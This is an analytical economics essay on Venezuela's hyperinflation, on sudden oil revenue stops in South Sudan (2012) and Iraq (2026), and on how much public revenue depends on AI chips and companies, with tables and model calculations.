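| 2017 | 54 | 1.9 | 12 | 1,120 | 863 | −15.7 |
| 2018 | 71 | 1.4 | – | 43,950* | 130,060 | −19.6 |
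| 2019 | 64 | 0.8 | – | 7,172* | 9,586 | −28 |
| 2020 | 42 | 0.5 | – | – | over 2,000 | −28 |
| 2021 | 71 | 0.6 | – | – | 686 | +1 |

*This figure is base money, which is cash plus the reserves that banks hold at the central bank. The figures for earlier years are for the broader money supply, which includes bank deposits.

Inflation had already reached 56% in 2013, when oil still cost $109 a barrel. The collapse in oil prices then made it worse by taking away the dollars that had been holding it down. Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, kept paying foreign bondholders until late 2017 and instead cut imports by more than 70% in three years. Factories and farms ran short of parts, seed and fertilizer, and the sectors that paid ordinary taxes shrank.

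By July 2015 the public deficit was almost a fifth of GDP, according to Caracas Chronicles' *When Inflation Stops Working* (2015). Foreign lenders wanted very high interest rates and the government had almost no savings, so the central bank created money to cover the deficit.

Economists disagree about whether printing money or the shortage of dollars did more to raise prices. An IMF working paper by Valerie Cerra, described in Central Banking's *IMF paper offers alternative explanation for Venezuelan inflation*, attributes the steep rise to falling oil revenue combined with the rationing of foreign currency. Olivo considers money growth the essential cause. Both economists reject the idea that public panic alone drove the inflation. Printing money and the dollar shortage probably both contributed, since the central bank was supplying more bolívars while import cuts left fewer goods to buy.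 But a shortage of goods can't by itself raise prices 1,300-fold in a year, as happened in 2018.

### What a government gains by printing money

A government that spends newly created money gets real goods and work for it. Its gain is:

gain per month = monthly growth of money × real value of the money people already hold

Suppose all the bolívars in the country can buy goods worth 10% of annual GDP. If the central bank creates 5% more bolívars and gives them to the government, the government can buy goods worth 0.5% of GDP. Prices rise, and everyone else's bolívars buy less. Economists call this loss the *inflation tax*.

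A government that creates money benefits by spending it before prices have fully reacted. Olivo's estimates show that this delay disappeared in Venezuela. Between January 2015 and November 2017, an extra 10 percentage points of monthly money growth was associated with less than 4 extra points of inflation, spread over that month and the next two. During the hyperinflation, it was associated with about 10 extra points in the same month.

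The government's gain from creating money peaked in 2017 at 11.4% of GDP, according to Francisco Rodríguez's *The end of Venezuela's hyperinflation* (2022). New money paid for 28.5% of public spending that year.

When money is losing its value, people hold less of it. They spend their wages the day they receive them, buy dollars, or stock up on rice and car parts. Cagan assumed that each additional point of inflation reduces their holdings by the same proportion. In the example below, the money supply grows at the same rate as prices. People hold money worth 10% of annual GDP when prices are stable, and each 10-point rise in monthly inflation reduces this by 22%.

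| Monthly inflation | Money people hold, % of annual GDP | Government's gain per month, % of annual GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 120% | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Up to 40% a month, faster printing brings in more. Beyond that it brings in less, because people abandon the currency faster than the central bank can add to it. In Cagan's formula, with inflation written as a fraction:

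money held = money held at zero inflation × e^(−a × inflation)

The number *a* measures how strongly people react to inflation, and the government's gain from printing money peaks when inflation equals 1/*a*. Here *a* is 2.5, so the gain peaks at 40% inflation. A government that needs 2% of GDP a month from printing can't get it at any rate of inflation, and if it keeps trying, prices accelerate without limit.

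Venezuelans did eventually abandon the bolívar. Based on Olivo's figures for money growth and inflation, the real value of base money fell by about two-thirds in 2018. By September 2019, the cash and bank deposits that people could readily spend were worth about 19% of what they had been in December 2017. To raise as much real revenue from printing money as before, the central bank would have had to expand the money supply more than five times as fast. By early 2022, all the bolívars in existence were worth about $1.1 billion, less than 2% of GDP, so the government could gain little by printing more.

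#### Did printing really defeat itself?

Rodríguez thinks Venezuela passed the peak and further printing then brought in less. His data fit this, since the government's gain from the inflation tax fell after 2018 to its pre-2015 level. In *Cagan's Paradox Revisited*, Benati looked for such a peak in 20 hyperinflations, from the French Revolution to Venezuela, and found almost no sign of one. In nearly all of them, the gain kept rising with inflation, or rose and then levelled off. Benati argues that economists find a peak because Cagan's formula always produces one. In an alternative formula by Allan Meltzer, people cut their money holdings more slowly as inflation climbs, so if inflation quadruples and holdings only halve, the gain doubles.

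Newly printed bolívars clearly bought the government less and less, but the Venezuelan data can't show whether slower printing in 2018 would have raised more in total. GDP fell by 47% between 2015 and 2018, and a smaller economy needs less money whatever the inflation rate. People also got used to paying in dollars, and many kept doing so when inflation slowed.

Rodríguez also asks why the government chose this tax. In Bolivia in 1984–85, a weak president faced a hostile congress and had no other source of money, but Maduro controlled the supreme court and the army and had stripped the opposition-led legislature of its powers. Rodríguez suggests that he chose it because of elections, since a government can spend new money before a vote and voters pay through higher prices afterwards. Venezuela held or prepared for national or regional votes in every year from 2015 to 2018, and the government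 relied less on printing after that. This explanation is plausible, but people were also getting rid of the currency by then, so printing would probably have raised less money even if Venezuela had held no elections.

### Taxes and wages that arrive late

Companies usually pay taxes weeks or months after the sales or profits they are based on. In the meantime inflation eats into what they owe:

share of value left = 1 ÷ (1 + monthly inflation)^(months of delay)

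When inflation is 4% a month, a tax that arrives three months late keeps 89% of its value, and at 50% a month it keeps 30%. In January 2019 Venezuelan prices rose by 197%, and at that rate the tax would keep less than 4%. Taxpayers therefore gain by delaying, and the treasury loses even if everyone eventually pays in full. Economists call this the *Olivera–Tanzi effect*, after Julio Olivera and Vito Tanzi. It creates a loop in which printing money raises inflation, inflation shrinks tax revenue, and the government prints more to cover the bigger deficit. In 2018 Venezuela's government tried to break the loop by making large companies pay some taxes in advance and much more often.

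Inflation also cuts the real value of government spending in the same way. If a teacher's salary stays the same for three months at 50% monthly inflation, it ends up with 30% of its original buying power, and a contractor's unpaid bill loses value just as fast. Hyperinflation thus cut public pay in a way no minister would have announced. Public spending averaged 33.8% of GDP in 2012–2018 and 22.3% in 2019–2021. GDP was also much smaller by then, so real spending fell by 73%.

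According to Rodríguez, the deficit had fallen to 3.9% of GDP by 2020. He concludes that hyperinflation ended mainly because it had destroyed the government's ability to pay for spending with new money. The central bank helped end it by making banks keep nearly all new deposits in reserve, which almost stopped lending, and the government tolerated the use of dollars. Olivo also finds that money growth fell sharply without major reform or foreign financial help, though he doubts that the reserve rules had much effect.

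Olivo and Rodríguez date the end of the hyperinflation differently. Olivo chooses January 2020, which gives a duration of 26 months. Rodríguez chooses December 2020, when central bank data show prices rising by 77.5% in a month, and counts 37 months. Rodríguez's date fits Cagan's rule better, because the rule requires monthly inflation to stay below 50% for a full year.

### How a shortage of cash cut oil output

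A country that suffers only a price collapse should recover when the price recovers. The price of Brent crude rose by about 60% between 2016 and 2018, but Venezuela's output fell by more than a third, so its oil was worth about the same in both years.

Output from an oilfield falls unless the operator keeps repairing old wells and drilling new ones. Much of Venezuela's crude is so thick that PDVSA has to mix it with lighter oil, some of it imported, before it can move through pipelines. All of this costs dollars. When the oil price fell, the government kept taking PDVSA's dollars for debt payments and imports, and the company stopped paying its suppliers. In 2016 the drilling services company Schlumberger cut back its work in Venezuela because of unpaid bills. Lower output left PDVSA with fewer dollars for the next year's maintenance.

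The company was already weak before the slump. Chávez had fired some 18,000 employees after a strike in 2002–03, and many of the skilled workers who stayed later quit when inflation destroyed the value of their salaries.

PDVSA also ran short of bolívars because of the official exchange rate. Suppose its local wage bill is 100 million bolívars and it must sell its dollars to the central bank for 10 bolívars each, so the wages cost it $10 million. If prices and wages double while the exchange rate stays at 10, the wages cost $20 million, although the price of oil hasn't changed. The central bank covered the shortfall by lending it newly created bolívars, which raised prices and wages again. *Credit-Fueled Demand and Shrinking Aggregate Supply* (2024) attributes the hyperinflation to this credit and to the overvalued currency, which made it hard for Venezuelan producers to compete. *The Political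 Economy of Venezuela and PDVSA* likewise describes a mismanaged company whose revenue kept falling while the government turned to the central bank.

A devaluation would have slowed this loop, but it would also have made imported food more expensive and ended the profits of people with access to cheap dollars.

Venezuela's oil revenue, estimated as price times output, fell by 92% between 2013 and 2020. Rodríguez, in *The economic determinants of Venezuela's hunger crisis*, also puts the loss at more than nine-tenths. He argues that this loss caused the country's hunger crisis, because Venezuela could no longer import enough food or farm supplies.

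### How much did US sanctions matter?

In August 2017 the US government barred Americans from buying new Venezuelan government bonds and from most new lending to PDVSA. In January 2019 it blocked dealings with PDVSA, so Venezuela lost its main cash customer.

*Scorched Earth Politics and Venezuela's Collapse* (Rodríguez, 2024) gives the largest estimate of the damage. Income per head fell by 71% between 2012 and 2020, and Rodríguez attributes 56% of that fall to the loss of access to world trade and finance. If income per head was 100 in 2012, it fell to 29, but would have fallen only to 68 without that loss. He compares the smaller fall, to 68, to other collapses that bad policy has caused.

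The 56% covers every politically caused restriction on Venezuela's access to world markets, though it is often read as an estimate of the sanctions' effect alone. It is therefore closer to an upper limit for the sanctions than to a central estimate. Rodríguez blames political actors for choosing strategies that severely harmed the economy. Feinberg (2025), reviewing Rodríguez's book in *The Collapse of Venezuela*, says the book puts more weight on concentrated presidential power and US sanctions than on corruption or bad economic policy.

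In 2019 a group of economists from Brookings and Harvard, including Dany Bahar and Miguel Ángel Santos, disputed his account, arguing that most of the deterioration in living conditions came before August 2017. The GDP figures partly support them. GDP was 24% lower in 2016 than in 2012, about a third of the total decline to 2020, but most of the cut in imports had happened by then.

The dispute about oil output is more evenly balanced. Rodríguez had compared Venezuela with Colombia, where output also fell after 2014. After the 2017 sanctions, Colombia's output stabilized while Venezuela's fell much faster. The critics replied that Colombia was a poor comparison. Changes at PDVSA could also explain the timing. In November 2017 Maduro put Manuel Quevedo, a general with no oil experience, in charge of the company, and the authorities arrested many of its managers. Investors already expected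 a default by then, so Venezuela could hardly have borrowed even without the sanctions. But the sanctions made it much harder to replace old bonds with new ones on easier terms, which a country close to default badly needs to do.

The 2019 oil sanctions probably did more damage. Output fell from 1.4 million barrels a day in 2018 to 0.5 million in 2020, and PDVSA had to sell at steep discounts through intermediaries. Some of that loss would have happened anyway, because output was already falling by half a million barrels a day each year and the pandemic reduced demand in 2020.

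Hyperinflation is much harder to blame on sanctions. Prices were already rising by 32% a month in October 2017, only two months after the first financial sanctions, and the government had relied heavily on printing money since 2015. The collapse in oil prices and the government's policies had produced a depression and very high inflation before the sanctions began. Sanctions made the depression deeper and longer, but how much depends heavily on how much oil one assumes PDVSA would have produced without them.

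### How the government outlasted the economy

Maduro stayed in power for more than 11 years after oil prices began to fall. He faced mass protests in 2014 and again in 2017, when more than 100 people died, but the security forces did not change sides.

Cheap dollars were one reason the regime held together. When a dollar at the official rate is worth ten times what it costs, whoever allocates the dollars can make friends rich without touching the budget. That favour became more valuable as dollars grew scarcer. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress in January 2026 that corruption was "the glue that held the regime together", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela's Oil Industry*. Rubio was defending an American intervention at the time, but the gap between the dollar's official price and its value supports his claim.

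The army received much of what remained. Officers ran ports, food distribution and a mining company, and from 2017 the oil company. They would probably have lost these positions under a new government, and some risked prosecution. Ordinary soldiers had less to gain, and the intelligence services watched them closely.

In 2016 the government introduced boxes of subsidized food, which it handed out through local committees tied to the ruling party. Poorer Venezuelans came to depend on the boxes and so had a reason not to be seen at protests.

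Nearly eight million people had left Venezuela by the mid-2020s. The state lost taxpayers and engineers, but the country became easier to rule. Many of those who left were young or educated and might otherwise have joined the opposition. Emigrants also sent money home, which helped their families survive and, as Olivo notes, took pressure off the exchange rate.

Maduro lost most of his voters because of the economic collapse, but he could stay in office without their support. The government jailed opponents and barred others from running. In July 2024 the electoral authority declared him re-elected without publishing detailed results, while voting records the opposition had collected showed its candidate winning by about two to one.

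### Who controls the oil money in 2026

American forces captured Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. Five months later, the same ruling elite was still in place and more than 400 political prisoners were still in jail, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In October Rodríguez promised elections but gave no date, CNN Chile's *Elecciones en Venezuela* reported.

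The US government now controls the oil income. Buyers pay into a US Treasury account that replaced a temporary one at a bank in Qatar. The Venezuelan central bank must request each release of money on the interim government's behalf and explain what it is for. 14ymedio's *El Gobierno de Trump gestionó 12.000 millones de dólares del petróleo* (2026) reports that the account received $12.26 billion between January and September and that Washington released $12.11 billion, or about 99%. So far the US government has used its control mainly to supervise spending rather than to withhold money.

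Most of the dollars go to Venezuelan banks, which sell them to companies and individuals for bolívars. This is almost the reverse of monetary financing, since the central bank takes bolívars out of circulation instead of adding to them. The dollar sales have slowed the bolívar's fall but not stopped it. Its official value dropped 6.3% between 1 October and mid-November, according to The Rio Times' *US-Run Account Props Up Venezuela's Bolívar* (2026).

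The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that oil exports grew from about 380,000 barrels a day in January to 1.1 million in April. New wells could not have raised exports that fast, so a lack of access to buyers must have been holding exports back. But January exports were unusually low because the United States had been stopping tankers, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of the earlier sanctions.

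Sanctions still block PDVSA, and American companies import its oil under special licences (Martinez, *Venezuela Sanctions Explained*, 2026). The interim government therefore depends on Washington, which could withdraw the licences and stop this supply overnight. The opposition would inherit the same dependence if it won an election. *US Warns Venezuela Opposition on Oil Deals* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that in December 2026 White House officials warned the opposition's leader, María Corina Machado, not to disturb American oil deals, the largest of which gives a Pentagon office a 35% stake.

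## When the revenue stops within weeks: South Sudan in 2012 and Iraq in 2026

Venezuela's oil revenue took seven years to fall by 92%. South Sudan gave up about 98% of its government revenue within weeks in early 2012, and the value of Iraq's oil exports fell by 87% between February and May 2026. Oil prices were high both times, but South Sudan's government shut down its own wells in a dispute over pipeline fees, and Iraq lost its main shipping route because of a war between other countries.

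### Why a stop is harsher than a price fall

The price collapses of 1986 and 2014 gave exporters months to arrange loans or pump more oil. When supply stops, nearly all the revenue disappears at once, and neither spare wells nor a devaluation can make up for it. Some costs also continue. In South Sudan, the expenses that oil companies ran up during the shutdown reduced the government's revenue after the restart, according to Muvawala and Mugisha (2014) in *South Sudan*, a country survey for the African Development Bank, the OECD and the UN.

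But a supply stop can end much faster than the slump after 1986 did. Iraq's monthly oil revenue returned to its pre-war level four months after its low.

An AI shutdown would also stop supply. It would be worse in one respect, because an AI company can't later sell the months of service it missed, as a country can with the oil it left in the ground.

### Why South Sudan turned off its oil

South Sudan became independent in July 2011 with three-quarters of the formerly united country's oil reserves. It has no coast, and its only export pipelines ran through Sudan to the Red Sea. The two governments could not agree on a fee for using them. Sudan began taking some of the oil, saying that it was owed unpaid fees, and South Sudan called this theft. In January 2012 South Sudan began shutting down all its oil production.

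South Sudanese officials said they could hold out until they had built another pipeline, and that people who had lived through a long civil war could manage a few years of hardship (Sudan Tribune, *South Sudan economy on the verge of collapse, World Bank warns*, 2012). An analyst in Juba, the capital, called the comparison with the war years "a little disingenuous" (Los Angeles Times, *South Sudan austerity budget in doubt; economic collapse feared*). The southerners had no government to pay for during the war, but by 2012 they had 400,000 civil servants and an army.

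The leaders gave up somewhat less than the 98% suggests, because Sudan's seizures had already reduced their oil income. Andrew Natsios, a professor of diplomacy at Georgetown University, made this point in the Los Angeles Times article *South Sudan may face fiscal collapse by July, leaked report says*.

#### The World Bank's warning

On 29 February, weeks after the decision, Marcelo Giugale of the World Bank briefed South Sudan's top officials on its likely effects. According to a record that the Sudan Tribune obtained, he told foreign donors the next day that neither President Salva Kiir nor his senior ministers "were aware of the economic implications" of the shutdown. Giugale said the World Bank had never seen a situation as dramatic.

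He gave the donors several forecasts of when the country would run out of foreign reserves. The spending levels in the first and last rows of the table are calculated from the size of the cuts.

| Government spending per month | Reserves run out |
|---|---|
| About 880 million South Sudanese pounds (no further cuts) | July 2012 |
| 500 million (a 43% cut) | October 2012 |
| About 200 million (a 77% cut) | December 2013 |

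All three forecasts imply that the government had roughly 4 billion pounds to spend, or about $1.4 billion at the official exchange rate. That was less than five months of spending. Giugale warned that "state collapse" would become a real possibility once the money was gone. He also expected the poverty rate to rise from 51% to 83% and the death rate of children under five to double.

Some experts found this exaggerated. Jason Hickel, then at the London School of Economics, told the Los Angeles Times that many South Sudanese had only just begun to benefit from oil, and that herders and farmers were unlikely to rush to buy dollars. The governor of South Sudan's central bank denied any danger of financial collapse.

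#### How the government got through

The government missed its first targets. In March it planned to spend 650 million pounds a month, but by April the plan had risen to more than 800 million, partly because the army invaded Heglig, Sudan's most important oil town. The army withdrew under international pressure. The cuts largely spared the wages of soldiers and civil servants.

The state did not collapse in July. In the fiscal year that began that month, the government held spending to 555 million pounds a month. Muvawala and Mugisha put the total cut at nearly 40% after inflation. Even at that rate, the original 4 billion pounds and the small amount of non-oil tax would have lasted only about eight months. Oil did not flow again until April 2013, almost 15 months after the shutdown began.

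South Sudan borrowed to replace the lost revenue. It had no debt at independence but owed $1.25 billion by June 2013, all due within a year. This included a $450 million advance on future oil and about as much from its own central bank. The government also left about $150 million of domestic bills unpaid. By then its reserves covered only six weeks of imports.

Giugale was right about the size of the problem but too pessimistic about what the government could do. Annual inflation reached 80% in May 2012, yet prices were falling a year later. The official exchange rate stayed in place, although dollars cost about 50% more on the parallel market for most of 2013. His forecasts for poverty and child deaths are harder to check. Muvawala and Mugisha report substantial harm to the population, especially the poor, but give no figures.

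Muvawala and Mugisha estimate that GDP fell by 21% in fiscal year 2011–12 and by 28% in 2012–13, or 43% in all. IMF and World Bank figures for calendar year 2012 show a drop of around half. The estimates differ partly because the shutdown covered almost all of 2012 but was spread over two fiscal years. Muvawala and Mugisha blame the contraction on austerity, but that can't be the main reason, because oil made up more than half of the economy. Stopping it would have cut GDP by about that much even if every farm and shop had carried on as usual.

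The shutdown did win South Sudan a concession from Sudan, which had asked for more than $30 a barrel in fees. In a September 2012 agreement, Sudan accepted about $10, plus a separate payment of around $3 billion spread over several years.

#### Did the shutdown help cause the civil war?

Civil war broke out in December 2013, eight months after the oil restarted. Muvawala and Mugisha attribute it to infighting in the ruling party, the Sudan People's Liberation Movement. Kiir had dismissed his vice-president and rival, Riek Machar, that July.

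Alex de Waal, a longtime researcher on the two Sudans, argued in 2014 that the shutdown had bankrupted the patronage system that kept rival commanders loyal. Vlaskamp found the same mechanism in African oil exporters after 1986, and it would explain why a quarrel between politicians split the army so quickly. But the government had protected soldiers' pay and was planning to raise monthly spending by two-thirds in January 2014, and inflation had fallen. Well-connected people could also still profit from buying dollars at the official rate, and in November 2013 they helped block a reform that would have ended this.

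The shutdown probably weakened the government's hold on its allies and so made war somewhat more likely. But the rivalry between Kiir and Machar began before the shutdown and could have led to war without it.

### How much Iraq lost

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. According to *Iraqi Dinar's Devaluation* (Tabaqchali, 2026), about 95% of Iraq's oil exports had passed through the strait, and oil supplied about 90% of government revenue. Iraq's only working pipeline to the sea ran north to the Turkish port of Ceyhan, and it carried little oil because airstrikes threatened the fields in the Kurdistan Region.

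Reports of Iraq's lowest monthly oil income range from $0.9 billion to $2.3 billion, but the higher figure mistakes a two-month total for one month's income. *Iraq struggles with July salary payments* (Mahmoud, 2026) gives the Oil Ministry's figures "in May and June" as 32.1 million barrels and $2.3 billion. *Iran war leaves Iraq running out of money* (Schaer and Adnan, 2026) treats about the same amount as a monthly income. The American University of Iraq, Sulaimani (AUIS) has separate figures for each month, mostly from SOMO, the state oil marketing company. They show about $0.9 billion in May and $1.4 billion in June, which add up to $2.3 billion. The low point was therefore about $0.9 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in February.

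The next table combines these figures with several others. The April revenue is from UN Iraq's *Agriculture and Food Security in Iraq* (2026). The September and October figures are estimates by the trade publication Iraq Oil Report, from Van Heuvelen's *Iraqi oil revenues rebound to pre-war levels* (2026) and *Iraqi oil revenues hit two-year high on October export surge* (2026). The November export rate is the oil minister's, as reported in Lee's *Iraq Oil Revenues hit $8.8bn in October* (2026).

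Iraq has not published a deficit for each month, so the last column is a rough estimate. Finance Ministry accounts in Annabaa's *العجز المالي العراقي.. عندما تتسع الفجوة بين إيرادات الدولة والتزاماتها* show that spending averaged 9.9 trillion dinars ($7.6 billion) a month from January to September. Growth rates from Annabaa and Tabaqchali imply that non-oil revenue covered about $1.1 billion of that. The government needed about $6.5 billion a month from oil to cover the rest, which happens to equal its monthly bill for pay, pensions and welfare.

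| 2026 | Exports, million barrels a day | Oil revenue, $ billion | Pay, pensions and welfare, $ billion | Estimated budget balance, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3.5 | 6.8 | 6.5 | +0.3 |
| March | 0.6* | – | 6.5 | – |
| April | – | 1.1 | 6.5 | −5.4 |
| May | 0.3 | 0.9 | 6.5 | −5.6 |
| June | 0.8 | 1.4 | 6.5 | −5.1 |
| July | 1.4 | – | 6.5 | – |
| August | 2.4* | – | 6.5 | – |
| September | 2.9 | 7.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
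| October | 3.5 | 8.6 | 5.6† | +2.9 |
| November | 3.6 | – | 5.6† | – |

*Calculated from reported percentage changes.
†The same pay in dinars, at the new exchange rate.

High oil prices helped very little at first. Iraq earned about $100 for each barrel it exported in May, compared with $69 in February, but it exported 91% fewer barrels.

The table lists oil revenue by month of export, but buyers pay about two months later. The treasury therefore still received normal payments in March and April and was shortest of cash from May to July. In the first nine months of 2026, spending exceeded revenue by 36.3 trillion dinars, or about $28 billion, compared with 8.1 trillion in the same months of 2025.

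### How Iraq kept paying

#### Treasury bills and the argument over printing

Iraq had no approved budget for 2026 when the crisis began, and after the November 2025 elections it did not form a new government until May. An emergency rule let ministries spend up to one-twelfth of the 2025 budget each month if the money was available.

The government first covered the gap by borrowing at home. The finance ministry sold treasury bills (short-term government debt), and domestic debt reached a record $79 billion (Kawach, 2026). But banks had limited money to lend, and Shafaq News (2026) described the central bank as the last line of defence because it could turn government debt into cash.

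Accounts differed on whether this amounted to printing money. UN Iraq, citing the credit rating agency Fitch, said the authorities had reportedly printed about 25 trillion dinars in recent months, which would cover more than two-thirds of the nine-month deficit. The central bank denied in June that it was printing money to fight the crisis.

Both sides could be right if they meant different things. A central bank that buys treasury bills from commercial banks with new money engages in monetary financing, even if it prints no banknotes. UN Iraq also states, without attributing it to Fitch, that the government used central bank financing to pay salaries and pensions, so the denial is hard to accept if it covers monetary financing in this broad sense. The 25 trillion figure is less certain.

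New money had a much milder effect in Iraq than in Venezuela because the Iraqi central bank had dollars to sell. Suppose a teacher spends newly created dinars on imported flour. The importer takes those dinars to the central bank to buy dollars for the next shipment, so the new money leaves circulation and foreign reserves fall. Consumer prices were up 4.3% in April. Reserves dropped from $98.7 billion in February to $91 billion at the end of May and $83 billion in August, partly because oil was bringing in so few dollars.

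#### Late salaries and halted projects

The government protected public pay by stopping almost all other spending. Schaer and Adnan report that pay, pensions and social security took up 99% of operating spending in May. Investment made up only 3.8% of all spending in the first nine months of the year. Contractors, farmers and energy companies waited to be paid, and the government could hardly start new projects without a budget.

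Salaries still came late. A teacher in Mosul said in August that his pay had been arriving later and later for about three months, so the delays began as soon as oil payments dropped. Many public employees had not received their July salaries by early August. A Finance Ministry official said the government was considering paying staff every 45 days instead of every month, but the government then denied this.

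University staff and employees of the electricity ministry held small protests in early August. Hayder al-Shakeri of Chatham House, a British think tank, expected protests to stay within particular professions at first, unlike the national uprising that began in 2019. He thought the government had learned how to contain protests, but that they could spread if late pay, power cuts and inflation coincided for long enough. None of the state employees Schaer and Adnan interviewed planned to protest.

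Iraqis had other reasons to wait. They could blame the blockade on a foreign war, and the government had delayed their pay but had not cut it. People rioted in Algiers in 1988 and Caracas in 1989 over losses that their own governments had imposed and that looked permanent.

#### The October devaluation and the IMF

On 7 October the government devalued the dinar from an official rate of 1,300 to the dollar to 1,500. The central bank said it wanted to help local industry compete with imports (Lee 2026, *CBI Confirms Devaluation of Iraqi Dinar*), but the budget was probably the more urgent reason. Van Heuvelen (2026), in *Iraq devalues currency as 2027 budget highlights fiscal squeeze*, described the change as a way to stretch oil revenue and reduce the real cost of the payroll.

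The timing made sense. With October's oil revenue of $8.6 billion, the new rate gives the treasury an extra 1.7 trillion dinars a month. In May, when monthly spending was close to 10 trillion, it would have added less than 0.2 trillion. Iraq used its reserves to hold the exchange rate while it had little oil to sell and devalued once it had dollars to convert. The devaluation cut the dollar value of public employees' salaries by 13%. Many shop prices may have adjusted earlier, since a dollar already cost more than 1,510 dinars on the parallel market by the summer.

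Iraq also asked the IMF for financial help, although Prime Minister Ali al-Zaidi had pledged not to borrow. The IMF was preparing to start talks in late October, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF says engaging with Iraq on preparing new bailout program* (2026). It expected Iraq's economy to shrink by 16% in 2026, compared with its earlier forecast of 6.8%.

### Oil returns, and so does a boom budget

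Exports recovered faster than many expected. In August Schaer and Adnan quoted a forecast by the consultancy Oxford Economics that traffic through the strait would stay well below normal on average until at least 2028. By October Iraq was exporting as much oil as in February, and its oil revenue was the highest in more than two years.

Iraq sold its oil at steep discounts to buyers willing to risk shipping it through the strait. It also trucked crude from the south to the Turkish pipeline and sent some overland through Syria. High world prices more than made up for the discounts, so in September Iraq earned slightly more from its oil exports than in February, even though it exported about a sixth less.

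The recovery could still reverse, because nearly all of the extra oil depends on the same strait. Two strong months are also not enough to pay back a year's borrowing and arrears.

The government nevertheless drafted its largest budget ever for 2027. *Iraq's biggest ever budget for 2027 built for boom times* (Mahmoud, 2026) reported on 26 October that the government planned to spend 217.2 trillion dinars and create more public jobs while asking the IMF for a bailout. Actual spending in 2025 was 141.2 trillion dinars. If monthly oil revenue stayed at its October 2026 level throughout 2027 and non-oil revenue held steady, the government would take in about 172 trillion dinars and run a deficit of about 45 trillion.

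Iraqi governments often spend less than they budget, so the actual deficit could be smaller. But the new jobs would be hard to cut in the next crisis. Al-Shakeri had warned in August that the incentive to reform weakens when oil money starts to flow again, and the draft budget suggests that this happened within weeks.

### How long a state can run without its main income

Revenue stopped more completely and for longer in South Sudan than in Iraq, which still sold some oil in its worst month. South Sudan also had far less money saved.

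| | South Sudan, 2012–13 | Iraq, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped the exports | Its own government | Iran |
| Lowest exports | None | 8% of February's level |
| Duration | Almost 15 months | 5 months at less than half of normal |
| Reserves at the start | Less than 5 months of spending | 13 months of spending |
| Cut in government spending | Nearly 40%, after inflation | About 11%, before inflation* |
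| Fall in GDP | 43% over two fiscal years | 16% in 2026 (forecast) |

*January to September, compared with the same months of 2025.

A government that chooses to shut down its oil production can prepare first, but South Sudan's leaders did not. They heard the World Bank's forecasts only after they had closed the wells, and adopted an austerity budget even later. They also could not restart exports alone, because the oil had to cross Sudan. The main donors warned that they would not replace the lost revenue and would limit their help to protecting the most vulnerable people. Iraq, by contrast, had not caused its crisis, and the IMF's managing director promised to support it "very firmly" (Lee, 2026, *IMF to Launch Programme Discussions with Iraq*). Iraq was also a much larger oil exporter, so the cause of the crisis may not fully explain the difference in support.

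Iraq's savings gave the government more time, but salaries still began to arrive late, even though the central bank held more than $90 billion in foreign reserves. A finance ministry can't simply spend those reserves; it has to borrow dinars, and Iraq was trying to do that without a budget. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that parliament's finance committee was still promising to pass a borrowing law months into the crisis.

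In August the Iraqi government said it could pay salaries for another 10 or 11 months from its $83 billion of reserves, its gold and its non-oil income. That estimate assumed it could spend reserves that were also needed to pay for imports and support the dinar. If the central bank had needed to keep $50 billion, enough for about five months of imports, $33 billion would have been left. That would have lasted about six months if exports had stayed at May's level and the government had paid all its bills on time. At the rate reserves actually fell that summer, when many bills went unpaid, it would have lasted about 10 months.

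Iraq's exports recovered before its savings ran out. South Sudan used up its savings and kept its government running on short-term loans. Lenders could expect repayment from oil once the pipelines reopened, but a government that intended a shutdown to be permanent could not offer that assurance.

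## How much public revenue comes from AI today

No large government depended on AI in late 2026 as heavily as Iraq depends on oil. South Korea probably comes closest, with perhaps 13% to 18% of its expected 2027 revenue depending on demand for AI chips. Taiwan may be in a similar position. California's share is somewhat lower, and the US federal government's is probably only a few percent. None of these governments publishes a figure for revenue from AI, so any estimate has to start from a figure they do publish, such as corporate tax receipts, and subtract what they would have collected without AI.

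### How AI money reaches a treasury

Of the public revenue that comes from AI, tax on company profits is the most like oil revenue. The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors. Few companies can make it and new factories take years to build, so when demand jumps, the price rises far above the cost of production and much of the profit is rent.

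Chip profits differ somewhat from oil rent because part of them repays factories and research that companies paid for in earlier, worse years. Economists call this part a *quasi-rent*. A state that took 80% of chip profits, as an oil state might take of oil profits, would soon have no new factories. South Korea takes roughly a quarter of large companies' profits, so a chip boom brings its treasury much less than an oil boom of the same size would bring Saudi Arabia's.

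Technology company staff pay ordinary income tax, but much of their pay comes in shares. Under the most common arrangement, an employee receives a batch of shares every month or quarter, and the tax office counts them as wages at that day's price. If 1,000 shares arrive when the price is $200 and the state's tax rate is 10%, the state collects $20,000. If the price halves before the next 1,000 shares arrive, the state collects only $10,000 from that batch, even though the employee has done the same work.

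Capital gains taxes react even more strongly, because they fall on the difference between the selling price and the purchase price. That difference shrinks faster than the share price, just as oil rent shrinks faster than the oil price. If an investor bought a share at $100 and its price drops by a quarter, from $200 to $150, the gain drops by half, from $100 to $50. Investors can also put off selling, and then the state collects no tax on those gains that year.

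Share-trading taxes depend on how much people trade, whether or not they make money. Data centres pay local property taxes and sometimes sales tax on their equipment, though many American states waive the sales tax to attract them. These payments are small for a national treasury but can be large for a county. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's biggest cluster of data centres, has been getting more than a third of its general revenue from them, though much of the computing there has nothing to do with AI. A government that owns shares in a chipmaker or an AI company can also collect dividends or sell the shares.

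### South Korea: from shortfall to windfall

South Korea's chip revenue fell sharply shortly before it boomed. In 2023 customers had more memory chips than they needed, and both big chipmakers made heavy losses on them. Korean companies pay much of their tax the year after they earn the profit, so corporate tax receipts were lowest in 2024. They fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 80.4 trillion in 2023 and 62.5 trillion in 2024.

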